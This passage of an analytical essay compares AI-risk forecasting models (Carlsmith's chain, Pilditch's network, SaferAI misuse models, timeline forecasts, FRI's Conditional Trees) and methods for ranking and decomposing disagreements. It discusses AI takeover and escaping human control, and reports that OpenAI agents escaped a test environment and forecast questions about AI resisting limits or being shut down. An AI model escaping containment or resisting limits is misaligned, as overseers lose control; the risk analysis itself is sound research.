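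Froolow acknowledges that the method is "incredibly brittle" if the links are correlated. For example, multiplying together each reviewer's six figures gives an average of 11.2% across the nine reviewers with complete answers. Mixing figures from different reviewers at random before multiplying lowers the average to 5.6%, because it separates the high figures of the consistently worried reviewers, who account for most of the risk.

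The distribution stayed lopsided under several checks. When the simulation used only the experts' answers, or an adjusted version of the figures from Carlsmith and his reviewers, 35% to 40% of the chains fell below 3%. Merging the six links into four barely changed the geometric mean. When all the answers for each link were within 1% of Carlsmith's, the simulation reproduced his total, as it should.

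Froolow compares simulated chains that give a risk of catastrophe below 3% with those that give one above 35%. The answers about incentives were almost the same in both groups. The answers that differed most were about deliberate misuse and whether nearly everyone loses power. Misuse is a poor guide to safety, though, because a low figure for that link means that people are likely to cause the catastrophe on purpose. That leaves the loss of power, and Froolow calls the problem of preventing it containment. Yet in the summary, Froolow says the difficulty of alignment is the best early way to tell low-risk worlds from high-risk ones. The two claims may be compatible if evidence about alignment will arrive sooner than evidence about containment, but Froolow doesn't explain this.

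Using the averages in the table and measuring in logarithms, containment accounts for about 62% of the gap between the experts' product and the full sample's, and the misuse link accounts for another 23%. Froolow also says that containment drives almost all of the difference, which is a stronger claim than these averages support.

In a follow-up analysis, letting the risk depend on time cut the estimate from 9.8% to 6.7%. Resampling the original six answers would not have revealed this drop, because it came from changing the model's structure.

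### Pilditch's network

Froolow expected the Modeling Transformative AI Risk project (MTAIR) to produce better numbers. MTAIR set out to map how the arguments about AI risk depend on one another. In his own contest entry, *Uncertainty, Structure, and Optimal Integration*, Toby Pilditch credits MTAIR with stressing those interactions. Neither Froolow nor Pilditch takes any figures from MTAIR or reports a ranking of its links.

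Pilditch is an expert on modelling complex inference and says he isn't one on AI. He built a Bayesian network with 11 variables, borrowing from criminal law the idea that a suspect needs means, motive and opportunity. In his network, a misaligned AGI can cause a catastrophe only if:

- it exists
- it has enough power to cause one (means)
- its goals are misaligned (motive)
- it can escape human control (opportunity)

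Some inputs come from Carlsmith and other published work, and Pilditch labels others as placeholders. He ran the network 10,000 times for each year, drawing the inputs from distributions, and got a 1.68% chance of catastrophe by 2070 (with a standard deviation of 1.25 percentage points) and a 6.53% chance by 2100.

He left the ranking of inputs to future work, but his tables contain enough data to begin it. Putting his central values through the network gives 1.6% for 2070, close to his simulated average. He gave each of the five variables that have no parents a standard deviation of 14.16 points. The table shows the effect of moving each one by that amount, with everything else at its central value. The last column gives each input's first-order index if only these five are uncertain.

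| Input for 2070 | Central value | Catastrophe if lower | Catastrophe if higher | First-order index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI's surroundings give it the levers to cause a catastrophe | 20% | 0.5% | 2.7% | 66% |
| Deployers can't tell what the AGI might do | 50% | 1.2% | 2.0% | 8% |
| AGI is feasible and affordable | 65% | 1.2% | 1.9% | 6% |
| A workable design exists | 65% | 1.2% | 1.9% | 6% |
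| Deployers don't understand the system they put it in | 40% | 1.4% | 1.7% | 1% |

One input dominates, and Pilditch highly recommends more research on it. It dominates because he gave every input the same uncertainty in percentage points, and 14 points is a much larger fraction of 20% than of 65%. If he had made each input's uncertainty the same fraction of its central value, the levers, feasibility and design would have tied.

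The network's structure matters because all four conditions for a catastrophe require a workable design, which has a 65% chance. Calculating the four probabilities separately and multiplying them would count that 65% four times and give roughly a quarter of the correct probability.

It also changes the role of incentives, which barely mattered to the reviewers or the survey respondents. Pilditch assumes an 80% chance of an incentive to deploy AGI if nobody can see the danger. If deployers can see that an AGI is misaligned and can escape control, he lowers this to 1%. As a result, the chance of catastrophe is 2.9% if deployers certainly can't see the danger and 0.2% if they certainly can. The 1% is a guess about how people would behave under pressure. If competition raised it to 30%, the chance of catastrophe by 2070 would rise from 1.6% to 2.1%.

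### Quantitative models of misuse

In 2025 researchers began to publish models whose inputs come partly from tests of AI systems. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of cyberattacks that use AI. Murray and several of the others work at SaferAI, a research organisation. Each model estimates the expected damage per year by multiplying four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success.

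The method, also described in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), starts with estimates for a world with little or no use of AI. Estimators then judge how each factor would change if an AI system reached a given level on a benchmark. Nine human experts did this for one of the nine risk models. The researchers also used language models to simulate experts for all nine.

To find which factors drove the increase in risk, Murray and colleagues calculated Shapley values, which divide credit by the same rule as Shapley effects. The factors multiply, so the researchers worked in logarithms, where a factor's credit is the logarithm of the ratio by which it grew. For example, if AI doubled the number of attackers and multiplied the chance of success by 1.5, the number of attackers would get 63% of the credit and the chance of success 37%.

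No single factor dominated across the nine models. A factor that was crucial in one could be insignificant in another, or could even have decreased. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest driver. The researchers also measured how much knowing one factor shifts the whole distribution of the total. By this measure, the four factors contributed about equally to the uncertainty.

Some of the falls were probably artefacts of the language models' ranges, which were often narrower and more symmetrical than the skewed ones used for the world without AI. Replacing a range that has a long upper tail with a narrow one lowers the average, even if the new range is meant to represent little effect from AI. In two of the nine models, this helped make total risk lower with 2025 AI systems than without AI.

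The results depended heavily on who made the estimates. In the risk model that both human experts and language models assessed, the language models' probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The experts predicted a much larger increase in total risk, in some cases more than ten times as large. The experts also disagreed with each other far more about quantities than about probabilities. This may be partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while the number of attackers has no such limit.

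Each simulation took all its factors from one expert, which preserves the correlations that Froolow's method loses. But the models leave out how defenders might respond to AI, so their results can't show that defence is important, even if it is.

In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), Jackson and colleagues instead describe a Bayesian network that they say represents the whole system of attack and defence, with protective measures as separate variables. Users can fix the state of any variable to explore a "what if" question. The sensitivity analysis the paper proposes could also show whether defence deserves more attention than any of the four factors in the SaferAI models. However, a standard Bayesian network can't contain loops, so it would struggle to represent attackers and defenders repeatedly adapting to each other.

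Jackson and colleagues, writing in September 2026, treat these as the two leading proposals. They also describe a framework by Anna Katariina Wisakanto and others that covers many more kinds of hazard. The framework sorts risks into bands instead of calculating one probability, so the sensitivity methods that need a single number don't apply to it directly.

### The shape of a curve in timeline forecasts

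Forecasts of when AI will reach a given ability are a useful comparison because new data can test their inputs every few months. The AI Futures Project, where Kokotajlo and Lifland work, built a model to forecast when an Automated Coder will arrive. This is an AI so good at coding that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. The developers published a basic sensitivity analysis, which found that some of the model's parameters matter much more than others. The project made the five most influential parameters the main sliders on the model's website.

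The original version of the model relied on time horizons, a measure from the evaluation group METR of the length of tasks AI can complete, based on how long those tasks take a person. Critics objected that the forecast depended on whether time horizons were growing exponentially, with each doubling taking the same amount of time, or superexponentially, with each doubling taking less time than the last.

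A simplified example shows why the shape of the growth curve matters. Suppose the next doubling takes five months and an Automated Coder is ten doublings away. An exponential trend gets there in 50 months. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, it takes 33 months. If the target is instead 20 doublings away, the exponential forecast moves to 100 months, but the superexponential one moves only to 44, and no target, however distant, can take more than 50. Assuming the superexponential curve therefore makes the forecast much less sensitive to the target's difficulty. Perturbing one input at a time around that curve would make the target look unimportant without revealing that the choice of curve is the reason.

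The forecasters now largely accept the criticism. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) says that disagreement about the superexponential trend can lead to "vastly different predictions", and that it is unclear what time horizon an Automated Coder would need. The update therefore adds two ways to estimate the date, from company revenue and from how much AI speeds up coding.

The simplest version of the coding method has three inputs. It assumes that the speed-up minus one doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's median estimates are a speed-up of 2 now, a doubling time of five months, and a speed-up of 20 for an Automated Coder. The speed-up minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The table changes one input at a time to other values that *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* mentions.

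| Input changed | New value | Months until Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 21 |
| Current speed-up | 1.04 | 44 |
| Current speed-up | 4 | 13 |
| Doubling time | 3.5 months | 15 |
| Speed-up needed | 32 | 25 |

Varying the current speed-up changes the forecast by far the most. At 1.04, the amount above one is only 0.04, which has to double almost five more times to reach the same target. This figure is the low end of a METR study that METR thought was biased downward, and Kokotajlo treats it as roughly a lower bound. The estimate of 4 comes from an April 2026 survey of Anthropic staff, who may overestimate how much AI helps them. Measuring how much AI speeds up programmers today more accurately would therefore narrow this forecast more than arguing about how good an Automated Coder has to be.

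Kokotajlo was struck that the time-horizon, coding and revenue methods gave him basically the same answer. Their agreement is some evidence that the date no longer depends on a single curve, but one person chose the inputs to all three. The forecasters also acknowledge in the update that they may have been biased towards their existing views.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the previous model had, in significant part because it assumed that AI would speed up AI research less before then. The 2026 forecasts also assume that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible. Governments could delay an Automated Coder by years if they decided to slow AI down, but a sensitivity analysis can't measure that effect when the model assumes no such slowdown.

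### Do the same few links dominate?

These cases only partly support the idea that a few links dominate. Two of Carlsmith's premises dominate if Thorstad's estimates are included, but five matter if they aren't. One input dominates Pilditch's network, mainly because of how he assigned the uncertainty. A few inputs matter most in the timeline model, while none of the four factors dominates across the SaferAI models. It is safer to expect some links to have a negligible effect than to expect one or two to determine the whole result.

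The link that recurs most often is whether people could stop misbehaving AI before nearly everyone lost power. It had the largest swing between Carlsmith and the superforecasters, his reviewers differed most on it in percentage points, and it accounted for most of the gap between the experts and the full sample in Froolow's survey. Pilditch's most important input, whether an AGI would have the means to cause a catastrophe, is closely related.

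This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the reviewers, superforecasters and survey respondents were all answering versions of Carlsmith's questions, and Pilditch borrowed several of his figures. The cyberattack models were built independently of his chain, but they don't include this link because they are about people misusing AI. Nobody has yet tested whether containment would rank first in a model of AI takeover that started from a different structure. Such a test would be hard to interpret, since Jackson and colleagues report no consensus on which kind of diagram suits which AI risk, and results from different kinds are difficult to compare.

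Incentives rank low more consistently, at least within Carlsmith's chain. Most people who answered his questions thought there would be strong reasons to build powerful AI, so they disagreed little on this point. Pilditch's network suggests that it is more useful to ask whether builders would still act on those reasons once they could see that a system was dangerous.

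## Which links are worth investigating?

A link that strongly affects the forecast can still be a poor choice for research. For example, the best evidence about containment may come too late to use. Research is also wasted if everyone already knows the answer or nobody would act differently after learning it.

The value of information is how much someone can expect to gain from learning the answer to a question. The gain can be a better decision or a better forecast, and ranking the same questions by each kind of gain sometimes produces opposite orders.

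### Information for a decision

The engineer Ronald Howard defined the value of information for decisions in a 1966 paper, *Information Value Theory*. It is how much better a person can expect to do by choosing after they hear the answer than by choosing now. For an uncertain quantity x:

value of learning x = E[max E(result | x)] − max E(result)

E stands for an average, and "max" means the person picks the action with the best average result. In the first term, they learn x before they pick. The value can't be negative, because they can always ignore what they learned.

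Jackson and Heath's software package for these calculations, *voi*, distinguishes three kinds of information. Perfect information settles everything uncertain, partial perfect information settles only some quantities, and sample information comes from an imperfect study. Someone with a causal map can use partial perfect information to calculate the value of learning about a single link.

Suppose a disaster has a 5% chance of happening and would cost $1 trillion. A government can spend $40 billion on a precaution that halves the risk. The precaution would prevent $25 billion of damage on average, so the government decides against it. Now suppose the government could first find out whether a certain event will happen. The event has a 20% chance of happening, and the risk of disaster is 15% if it happens and 2.5% if it doesn't.

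If the event is coming, the precaution prevents $75 billion of damage on average, for a net gain of $35 billion. If it isn't, the precaution prevents only $12.5 billion on average, so the government still declines. The answer is therefore worth 20% × $35 billion, or $7 billion. Knowing for certain whether the disaster itself was coming would be worth 5% × ($500 billion − $40 billion), or $23 billion.

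The $7 billion depends on the price of the precaution. At $10 billion the government should buy the precaution whatever the answer is, and at $100 billion it should never buy it, so the answer is worth nothing at either price. The answer is also worth nothing if it arrives too late to act on.

Imperfect evidence can be worth much less than a certain answer. Suppose a study predicts correctly 80% of the time whether the event will happen. It will predict the event 32% of the time, and half of those predictions will be false alarms. A prediction of the event therefore raises the risk of disaster only to 8.75%. The precaution is barely worth its $40 billion cost at that risk, so the study is worth only $1.2 billion. If the study costs $2 billion, the government shouldn't commission it.

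### Information for a forecast

Many forecasters have no particular decision in mind, and few would agree on a price for human extinction. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, a report for the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), use a measure that needs neither. Let U be the outcome and c the event that a question asks about:

VOI = P(c) × D(P(U | c), P(U)) + P(not c) × D(P(U | not c), P(U))

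D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability is from another:

D(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The formula averages how far each of the two answers would move the forecast, weighted by how likely each answer is. The result is in nats, the unit of information based on natural logarithms. A fair coin toss carries 0.69 nats.

An oracle who could say whether the outcome will happen would provide the most information possible. This maximum is the entropy of the outcome:

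maximum = −P(U) ln P(U) − (1 − P(U)) ln(1 − P(U))

Dividing the first quantity by the second gives the share of the oracle's information that a question is expected to provide. McCaslin and colleagues use this share as their main score, partly because a person who thinks extinction is very unlikely can learn little in absolute terms.

In the same example, the outcome has a 5% probability and the event has a 20% probability. If the event happens, the forecast rises to 15%, a divergence of 0.070 nats. If it doesn't, the forecast falls to 2.5%, a divergence of 0.008 nats. The weighted average is 0.020 nats. The oracle would provide 0.199 nats, so the question gives about 10% of the oracle's information.

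The table compares this question with three others about an outcome that has a 5% chance.

| Chance of the event | Outcome if it happens | Outcome if it doesn't | Lift | Share of the oracle's information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15% | 2.5% | 3 | 10% |
| 0.2% | 50% | 4.9% | 10 | 0.8% |
| 50% | 6% | 4% | 1.2 | 0.5% |
| 20% | 25% | 0% | 5 | 43% |

The 0.2% event has by far the highest lift, but the forecaster will almost certainly learn that it didn't happen, which barely changes the forecast. The 50% event is as likely to happen as not, but neither answer changes the forecast much. The last event is necessary for the outcome, but it still provides less than half of the oracle's information.

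A question also loses value as its answer becomes more certain. If later news makes the first event 95% likely, the forecast rises to 14.4%. Finding out whether the event happens would then provide only 1% of the oracle's information.

New information can make a forecaster less certain, as when it moves their estimate from 5% to 15%. A footnote in McCaslin and colleagues' report equates the divergence for a positive answer with a fall in uncertainty, but the two are equal only on average over both answers.

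The forecasting measure and the decision measure can also rank events differently. When the precaution costs $100 billion, learning in advance whether the 20% event will happen is worth nothing to the government, although it provides 10% of the oracle's information. Learning whether the 0.2% event will happen provides less than 1%, but it is worth $0.3 billion, because that event would raise the risk to 50% and make the precaution worth buying.

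The forecasting measure ranks questions near the end of a chain higher, as lift does. The next table uses Carlsmith's figures. Each row shows how much a forecaster would learn from finding out whether that premise and all the earlier ones hold.

| Premises hold as far as | Chance | Catastrophe if they do | Share of the oracle's information |
|---|---|---|---|
| APS systems feasible | 65% | 7.9% | 11% |
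| Strong incentives | 52% | 9.9% | 17% |
| Safe systems much harder to build | 20.8% | 24.7% | 43% |
| Trillion-dollar damage | 13.5% | 38% | 56% |
| Nearly everyone loses power | 5.4% | 95% | 95% |

The largest step, 39 points, comes from learning whether nearly everyone loses power, but by then the information is useless. The next largest, 25 points, comes from learning how hard it is to build safe systems, which researchers can already study.

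### How the Conditional Trees study found its questions

McCaslin and colleagues wanted to find events that would change people's minds about the risk of human extinction from AI early enough to be useful. Between May 2022 and October 2023, they interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. They found the experts through their funders and their own networks. Thirteen of the 21 experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 above 10%, and only one put it below 1%.

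Each interview took about an hour:

1. The expert gave a probability that AI would cause the human population to fall below 5,000 by 2100.
2. They brainstormed events that could happen by an early date, usually 2030, that were at least 10% likely and would raise this probability a lot.
3. They chose the best event, or combined several, and said what their probability of extinction would be if it happened.
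4. They repeated the exercise for later dates, often 2050 and 2070, assuming the earlier events had happened.

The result is a conditional tree, a simple Bayesian network that links near-term events to extinction. The researchers offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview produced one of the most valuable questions.

A separate team turned the ideas into 75 questions. For example, one expert had suggested conflicts over power-seeking that lead people to shut an AI down. From this, the team wrote a question about whether, by 2050, developers will try to disable or destroy an AI that cost at least $5 million after it does something such as hacking, taking over a bank account or resisting limits on its activities.

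Eight superforecasters who were sceptical of AI risk and had taken part in FRI's adversarial collaboration then spent about a minute on each question. The researchers used these quick answers, together with ratings from five colleagues standing in for worried experts, to choose a shorter list. The superforecasters spent around 20 minutes on each remaining question. Eleven experts concerned about AI risk answered random selections of three or six questions, so only four to six of them rated each question.

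### Which questions were most informative?

The superforecasters' average probability of extinction was 0.25%, and the experts' was 16.8%. The table shows selected questions, with each group's average score as a share of the oracle's information. The last question came from a forecasting platform and the others from the interviews.

| Question | Deadline | Chance (superforecasters) | Lift (superforecasters) | Score (superforecasters) | Score (experts) |
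|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over a million people and the response is ineffective | 2050 | 6% | 23 | 6.3% | not asked |
| AI shuts many people out of voting, travel, banking or other basics | 2030 | 16% | 13 | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| Deep learning revenue doubles every two years | 2030 | 33% | 2.5 | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| Developers shut down a power-seeking AI | 2050 | 38% | 2.4 | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Experts think extinction-level pathogens will be feasible and cheap | 2030 | 39% | 1.9 | 1.4% | 0.2% |
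| Heavy AI spending, alignment hard, little political attention | 2070 | 38% | 1.3 | 0.5% | 10.2% |
| No aligned AGI exists | 2070 | 34% | 0.8 | 0.4% | 14.7% |
| Machines match human intelligence | 2040 | 53% | 1.0 | 0.1% | 4.2% |

The researchers compared 13 interview questions with 10 of the most popular AI questions on the platforms Metaculus and Manifold. Nine of the 13 scored higher with the superforecasters than any platform question. Among questions with deadlines up to 2030, the interview questions were nine times as informative on average (p = .025). For later deadlines they were eleven times as informative, but that difference wasn't statistically significant (p = .10). Two of the platform questions, about a language model beating a top grandmaster at chess and an AI making a full-length film, scored 0.00%.

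The ninefold advantage probably overstates what a typical interview question is worth. Most of the 13 reached the final survey because they did well in the quick round, whereas the researchers chose the platform questions for popularity. One question they drew at random from the bottom half of the quick round, about AI making purchases on its own, scored only 0.02%. The comparison also depends on the sceptics' ratings. The experts rated only two of the platform questions, but they found the one about machines matching human intelligence more informative than all but two of the interview questions they saw.

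The superforecasters seem to favour questions about visible harm, while the experts also seem to learn a lot from questions about whether anyone has aligned AI. The superforecasters' average forecast fell when they assumed there would be no aligned AGI by 2070, perhaps because they took that as a sign that nobody had built AGI.

The experts also found questions about 2050 and 2070 much more informative than questions about 2030, with average scores of 5.9% and 0.63% (p = .043). However, waiting for the answers to those later questions leaves fewer years to use them.

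### How far can eight raters be trusted?

When so few people score the questions, one of them can decide the ranking. The question about AI shutting people out of basic services came top for 2030 because one superforecaster gave it a score of 25%. That person thought the event had only a 0.5% chance of happening but would raise the risk of extinction from 0.1% to 10%, which gives 25% in the formula. The other seven people's scores averaged only about 0.5%, and three of them wouldn't have changed their forecast at all. The top question for 2050 also came first because of one person's strong opinion.

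In the quick round, the same superforecaster had scored the question about basic services at 1.8% and the pathogen question at 43%. In the longer survey, the pathogen question got 1.2%, possibly because its wording had changed. Across all the 2030 questions, the correlation between people's scores in the quick round and the longer survey was 0.03. Everyone had scored the revenue question at zero in the quick round, but it came second in the longer survey. The scores for later deadlines were much more stable, mostly because the same question came far ahead of the rest both times.

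No two individual questions had average scores that differed by a statistically significant amount. The study is therefore decent evidence that people can find better questions by looking for them, but only weak evidence about which questions are best.

The scores are also calculated as if the forecasters' own conditional probabilities were correct. McCaslin and colleagues point out that nobody knows how accurate people are at conditional forecasts, or at any forecasts this far ahead. Some participants at first gave the event and extinction together a higher probability than extinction overall, which is impossible, and were asked to revise their answers.

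It can even be unclear whether an event should raise or lower a forecast. In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, Will Aldred asked why the experts were so sure that a warning shot, such as a power-seeking AI that has to be shut down, would be bad news. A warning shot would suggest that AI is dangerous, but it could also frighten governments into acting. If the two effects cancel out for a forecaster, asking whether a warning shot will happen has no value to them, however important each effect is.

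Information from several questions can overlap, so their scores can't be added together. Seven superforecasters therefore judged all 16 combinations of answers to four of the top questions. On average, their forecast would rise to 10.7 times its starting level if all four events happened and fall to 0.3 times if none did. Between the surveys, their average starting forecast had risen from 0.25% to 0.94%, because two of them had roughly quadrupled theirs. Most of the questions would have changed the forecast by less than that.

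### What has happened to the questions since?

The researchers suggested asking the participants for new forecasts once the 2030 questions resolve, to see if they change their minds as much as they predicted. That test is still years away. The question with the earliest deadline, 2026, is about AI doing work such as writing review articles and commercial apps by itself, but the longer survey didn't include it.

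In August 2024, FRI posted the extinction question and four of the indicators online, including in the series Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024). The four cover mass deaths, basic services, revenue and shutting down a power-seeking AI. McCaslin and colleagues had worried that such complicated questions would attract few forecasters, and so far they have been right. The popular questions in the study had each attracted hundreds of people, but by November 2025, Metaculus' *Between 2023 and 2030, will revenue from deep learning double every two* (2024) had 29 forecasters, who put the chance at 40%. In January 2025, Metaculus' *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?* had 16 forecasters, who put the chance at 7.9%, about half the superforecasters' figure.

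The power-seeking question is the most likely of the four to resolve early. Manifold's *Before 2050, will an AI system be shut down due to exhibiting* stood at 66% in May 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI paused training for the second time after its agents escaped from a secure test environment, as Kahn reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026). Escaping might count as resisting the developers' limits, but a pause in training isn't clearly an attempt to disable or destroy a system. The resolution could therefore depend mainly on how someone interprets the rules, and a forecaster could learn less from it than expected.

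Manifold also opened a market on the chance of extinction given each answer, but almost nobody had traded in it by May 2026, and its prices contradicted each other. In *Conditional on the following events, before 2100, will AI cause the human*, extinction had a 13% chance if revenue kept doubling and 5% if it didn't, so the overall chance was at most 13%. But extinction had a 45% chance if developers shut down a power-seeking AI and 13% if they didn't, so the overall chance was at least 13%. These prices are consistent only if the revenue growth is certain and the shutdown is impossible.

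### Who would learn most from the pace of AI progress?

The same formula works for Ann, Ben and Carla, who disagree about how likely or how dangerous rapid AI progress is. For each of them, finding out in 2030 whether progress had been rapid would provide a different share of the oracle's information:

| | Chance of rapid progress | Risk if rapid | Risk if slow | Total | Share of the oracle's information |
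|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 25% | 5% | 1% | 2% | 7% |
| Ben | 75% | 5% | 1% | 4% | 3% |
| Carla | 25% | 13% | 1% | 4% | 17% |

Ben and Carla have the same total, but Carla would learn almost six times as much. Seeing rapid progress would raise Ben's forecast only from 4% to 5%, because he already expects it, but it would more than triple Carla's. If they could pay for only one study, she would have good reason to choose one that forecasts AI progress, while he might do better to find out whether rapid progress is as dangerous as she thinks.

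## How can two people find the links on which they differ?

Two forecasters who have put figures on the same causal map can trade figures to find out where they differ. In this swap test, one forecaster replaces a single figure with the other's, leaves the rest of the map unchanged and recomputes the total. The other then does the same with the first forecaster's figure. This is one-at-a-time perturbation, except that the size of each change comes from the other person's estimate, so nobody has to guess a plausible range.

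Suppose Dina and Emil agree that a catastrophe will happen only if developers build AI that could take over, the AI tries to, and nobody stops it. Each figure below is conditional on the earlier links holding.

| Link | Dina | Emil | Dina's total with Emil's figure | Emil's total with Dina's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers build AI that could take over | 80% | 70% | 17.5% | 1.6% |
| It tries to take over | 50% | 5% | 2% | 14% |
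| Nobody stops it | 50% | 40% | 16% | 1.75% |
| Total with own figures | 20% | 1.4% | | |

Adopting Emil's figure for the second link would bring Dina's forecast almost into agreement with his, and adopting Dina's figure would move Emil's forecast most of the way to hers. No other swap would narrow the gap nearly as much, so if they have an hour to talk, they should spend it on whether such an AI would try to take over.

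Swapping the first link lowers Dina's total by 2.5 points but raises Emil's by only 0.2. The changes are similar relative to their totals, at 12.5% of hers and 14% of his. In percentage points, a swap changes a person's total by the difference between the two figures for that link times the product of that person's other links. The difference is 10 points for both, but Dina's other links multiply to 25% and Emil's to 2%. Emil is so confident that the AI wouldn't try to take over that whether anyone builds it hardly affects his forecast. Dina could reasonably want to discuss the first link, since adopting his figure would lower her total by more than Emil's entire forecast, and Emil could just as reasonably find the discussion pointless.

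Swapping the second link moves the two forecasts by much more similar amounts, 18 points for Dina and 12.6 for Emil, because they nearly agree about the other two links. So if a swap in a chain moves one person's forecast far more than the other's, their main disagreement is probably about a different link.

### Splitting the gap in a chain

The gap between Dina and Emil is 18.6 points. Dina's three swaps add up to 24.5 points and Emil's to about 13, so we can't read either set as shares of the gap. Ratios work better. Dina's total is 14.3 times Emil's, and that is exactly the product of the ratios for the three links, 1.14 × 10 × 1.25. In logarithms, each link gets its own term:

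ln(20% / 1.4%) = ln(80% / 70%) + ln(50% / 5%) + ln(50% / 40%)

If we divide each term by the total, the first link accounts for 5% of the gap, the second for 87% and the third for 8%. The shares are the same whichever forecaster we start from.

Multiplying the shares by 18.6 converts them to 0.9, 16.1 and 1.6 percentage points. Researchers who study energy use have a method that does this, the logarithmic mean Divisia index (LMDI). *The LMDI approach to decomposition analysis* (2005), a practical guide, cites an earlier comparison of several methods in which LMDI was the preferred one.

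The same calculation works for Carlsmith and the superforecasters who assessed his six premises. His probabilities multiply to 5.1%, about 25 times the product of their medians.

| Link | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Ratio | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APS systems feasible | 65% | 80% | 0.81 | −6% |
| Strong incentives | 80% | 90% | 0.89 | −4% |
| Safe systems much harder to build | 40% | 58% | 0.69 | −12% |
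| Trillion-dollar damage | 65% | 25% | 2.6 | 30% |
| Nearly everyone loses power | 40% | 5% | 8 | 65% |
| Loss of power is a catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 2.4 | 27% |

The links with negative shares are those on which the superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith. They partly offset the other links, so the overall gap understates the disagreement. On the last three links alone, Carlsmith's combined figure is 49 times the superforecasters'.

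Agreeing about a link can therefore widen the gap between two people's totals. If Carlsmith accepted the superforecasters' figures for the first three premises, his total would double to 10.3% and would be 49 times theirs instead of 25 times. This would still be progress, because they would then disagree about only the other three premises.

Differences can also cancel, as they did for two of Carlsmith's reviewers. Suppose one person gives the links of a chain 80%, 50% and 25%, and another gives the same links 50%, 25% and 80%. Both totals are 10%, though the two people disagree about every link. There is no gap between the totals to divide among the links, but the ratios of the first person's figures to the second's (1.6, 2 and 0.31) still show the disagreement. If the first person adopted the second's figure for the last link, their total would rise to 32%.

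### When the order of the swaps matters

In a map with branches, the totals usually don't split so neatly by link. Ann, whose forecast appeared earlier, gives rapid AI progress a 25% chance. She puts the risk of catastrophe at 5% if progress is rapid and 1% if it isn't, so her total is 2%. Faye accepts the 1%, but she thinks rapid progress is 75% likely and would carry a 13% risk, so her total is 10%.

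To explain the 8-point gap, we can turn Ann's map into Faye's one figure at a time:

| Order | After the first swap | After the second swap | Credit for speed | Credit for danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of rapid progress, then its risk | 4% | 10% | 2 points | 6 points |
| Risk of rapid progress, then its chance | 4% | 10% | 6 points | 2 points |

Whichever figure we swap second gets three times as much credit as the first, because each figure matters more when the other is high. Taking logarithms doesn't stop the credit from depending on the order, because the first swap doubles the total and the second multiplies it by 2.5, whichever figure we swap first.

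In *Why did the distribution change?*, Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues (2021) set out this procedure for any two sets of probabilities on the same causal map. They warn that the result may be arbitrary if it depends on the order, so they average over all the orders, as Shapley effects do for uncertainty. Ann and Faye's gap then splits into 4 points for speed and 4 for danger.

Budhathoki and colleagues tried the method on US census records from 1994, to explain why more men than women earned over $50,000 a year. In their map, education affects occupation, and both affect income. Nearly all of the gap came from the link between education and occupation, since men and women with the same education tended to have different jobs. Differences in education itself, and in what people earned given their education and job, contributed almost nothing. This answer depends on the map being right,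 and they leave open how badly a wrong map would distort it.

Demographers had been using swaps like these for longer. In *Algorithm for decomposition of differences between aggregate demographic measures*, Andreev, Shkolnikov and Begun replaced one population's figures with another's, cell by cell, to explain gaps in measures such as life expectancy. DemoDecomp's documentation for this method, *implementation of the decomposition algorithm of stepwise replacement*, cautions that each cell's contribution can vary greatly with the order of replacement, although the contributions always sum to the gap. By default, the program averages the results of replacing the first population's figures with the second's and the reverse.

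That shortcut works well for Dina and Emil. Here are their contributions in percentage points:

| Link | Swapped in order | Swapped in reverse order | Average of the two | Average over all six orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers build it | 2.5 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| It tries to take over | 15.8 | 14.4 | 15.1 | 15.2 |
| Nobody stops it | 0.4 | 4.0 | 2.2 | 2.1 |

With three links, the last column is a weighted average of a link's effects in different swap orders. Its effect when swapped first and its effect when swapped last each get a weight of one third, and its effects when swapped second, after one or the other of the remaining links, each get one sixth. In *The groupwise decomposition*, Paglino (2026) uses these weights to measure how much different groups contribute to a gap between populations, and proves that the contributions sum exactly to the gap however nonlinear the measure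 is.

Averaging over orders is a fair compromise for Ann and Faye, because neither forecast changed into the other and so no order is the real one. Zhou, Janzing and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Unified Approach to Interpretable Causal Root Cause Attribution* that averaging misleads when the changes could have happened in only one order. They study online shops, where revenue is the number of units sold times the average price. If a change in price comes first and then affects sales, averaging gives half the weight to an order that could never have occurred. Their objection is more relevant to one person who revised a forecast in known steps and wants to explain the change.

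Budhathoki and colleagues also describe a split that doesn't depend on the order. It compares two people's probabilities for everything on the map using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which always divides into one term per variable. Measured from Ann's map to Faye's, the speed of progress accounts for 94% of the difference, because 25% and 75% are much further apart than 5% and 13%. This works well for finding where two people's maps differ most. But the split counts every difference, including any that have no effect on the risk of catastrophe, so it's a poor way to explain why their totals differ.

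### The "doom debate" map

All of these methods need two people to put figures on the same map. Nine participants in AI Safety Camp 2026, a programme in which small teams work on AI safety projects, built one for this purpose and released it in May 2026. Sean Herrington led the project. He wanted a structure that people could accept whatever they believed about AI, which he calls "worldview independence". The tree therefore consists of either-or splits:

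1. AI makes the catastrophe more likely, or it doesn't.
2. If it does, most of the danger comes from a single AI, or it comes from several.
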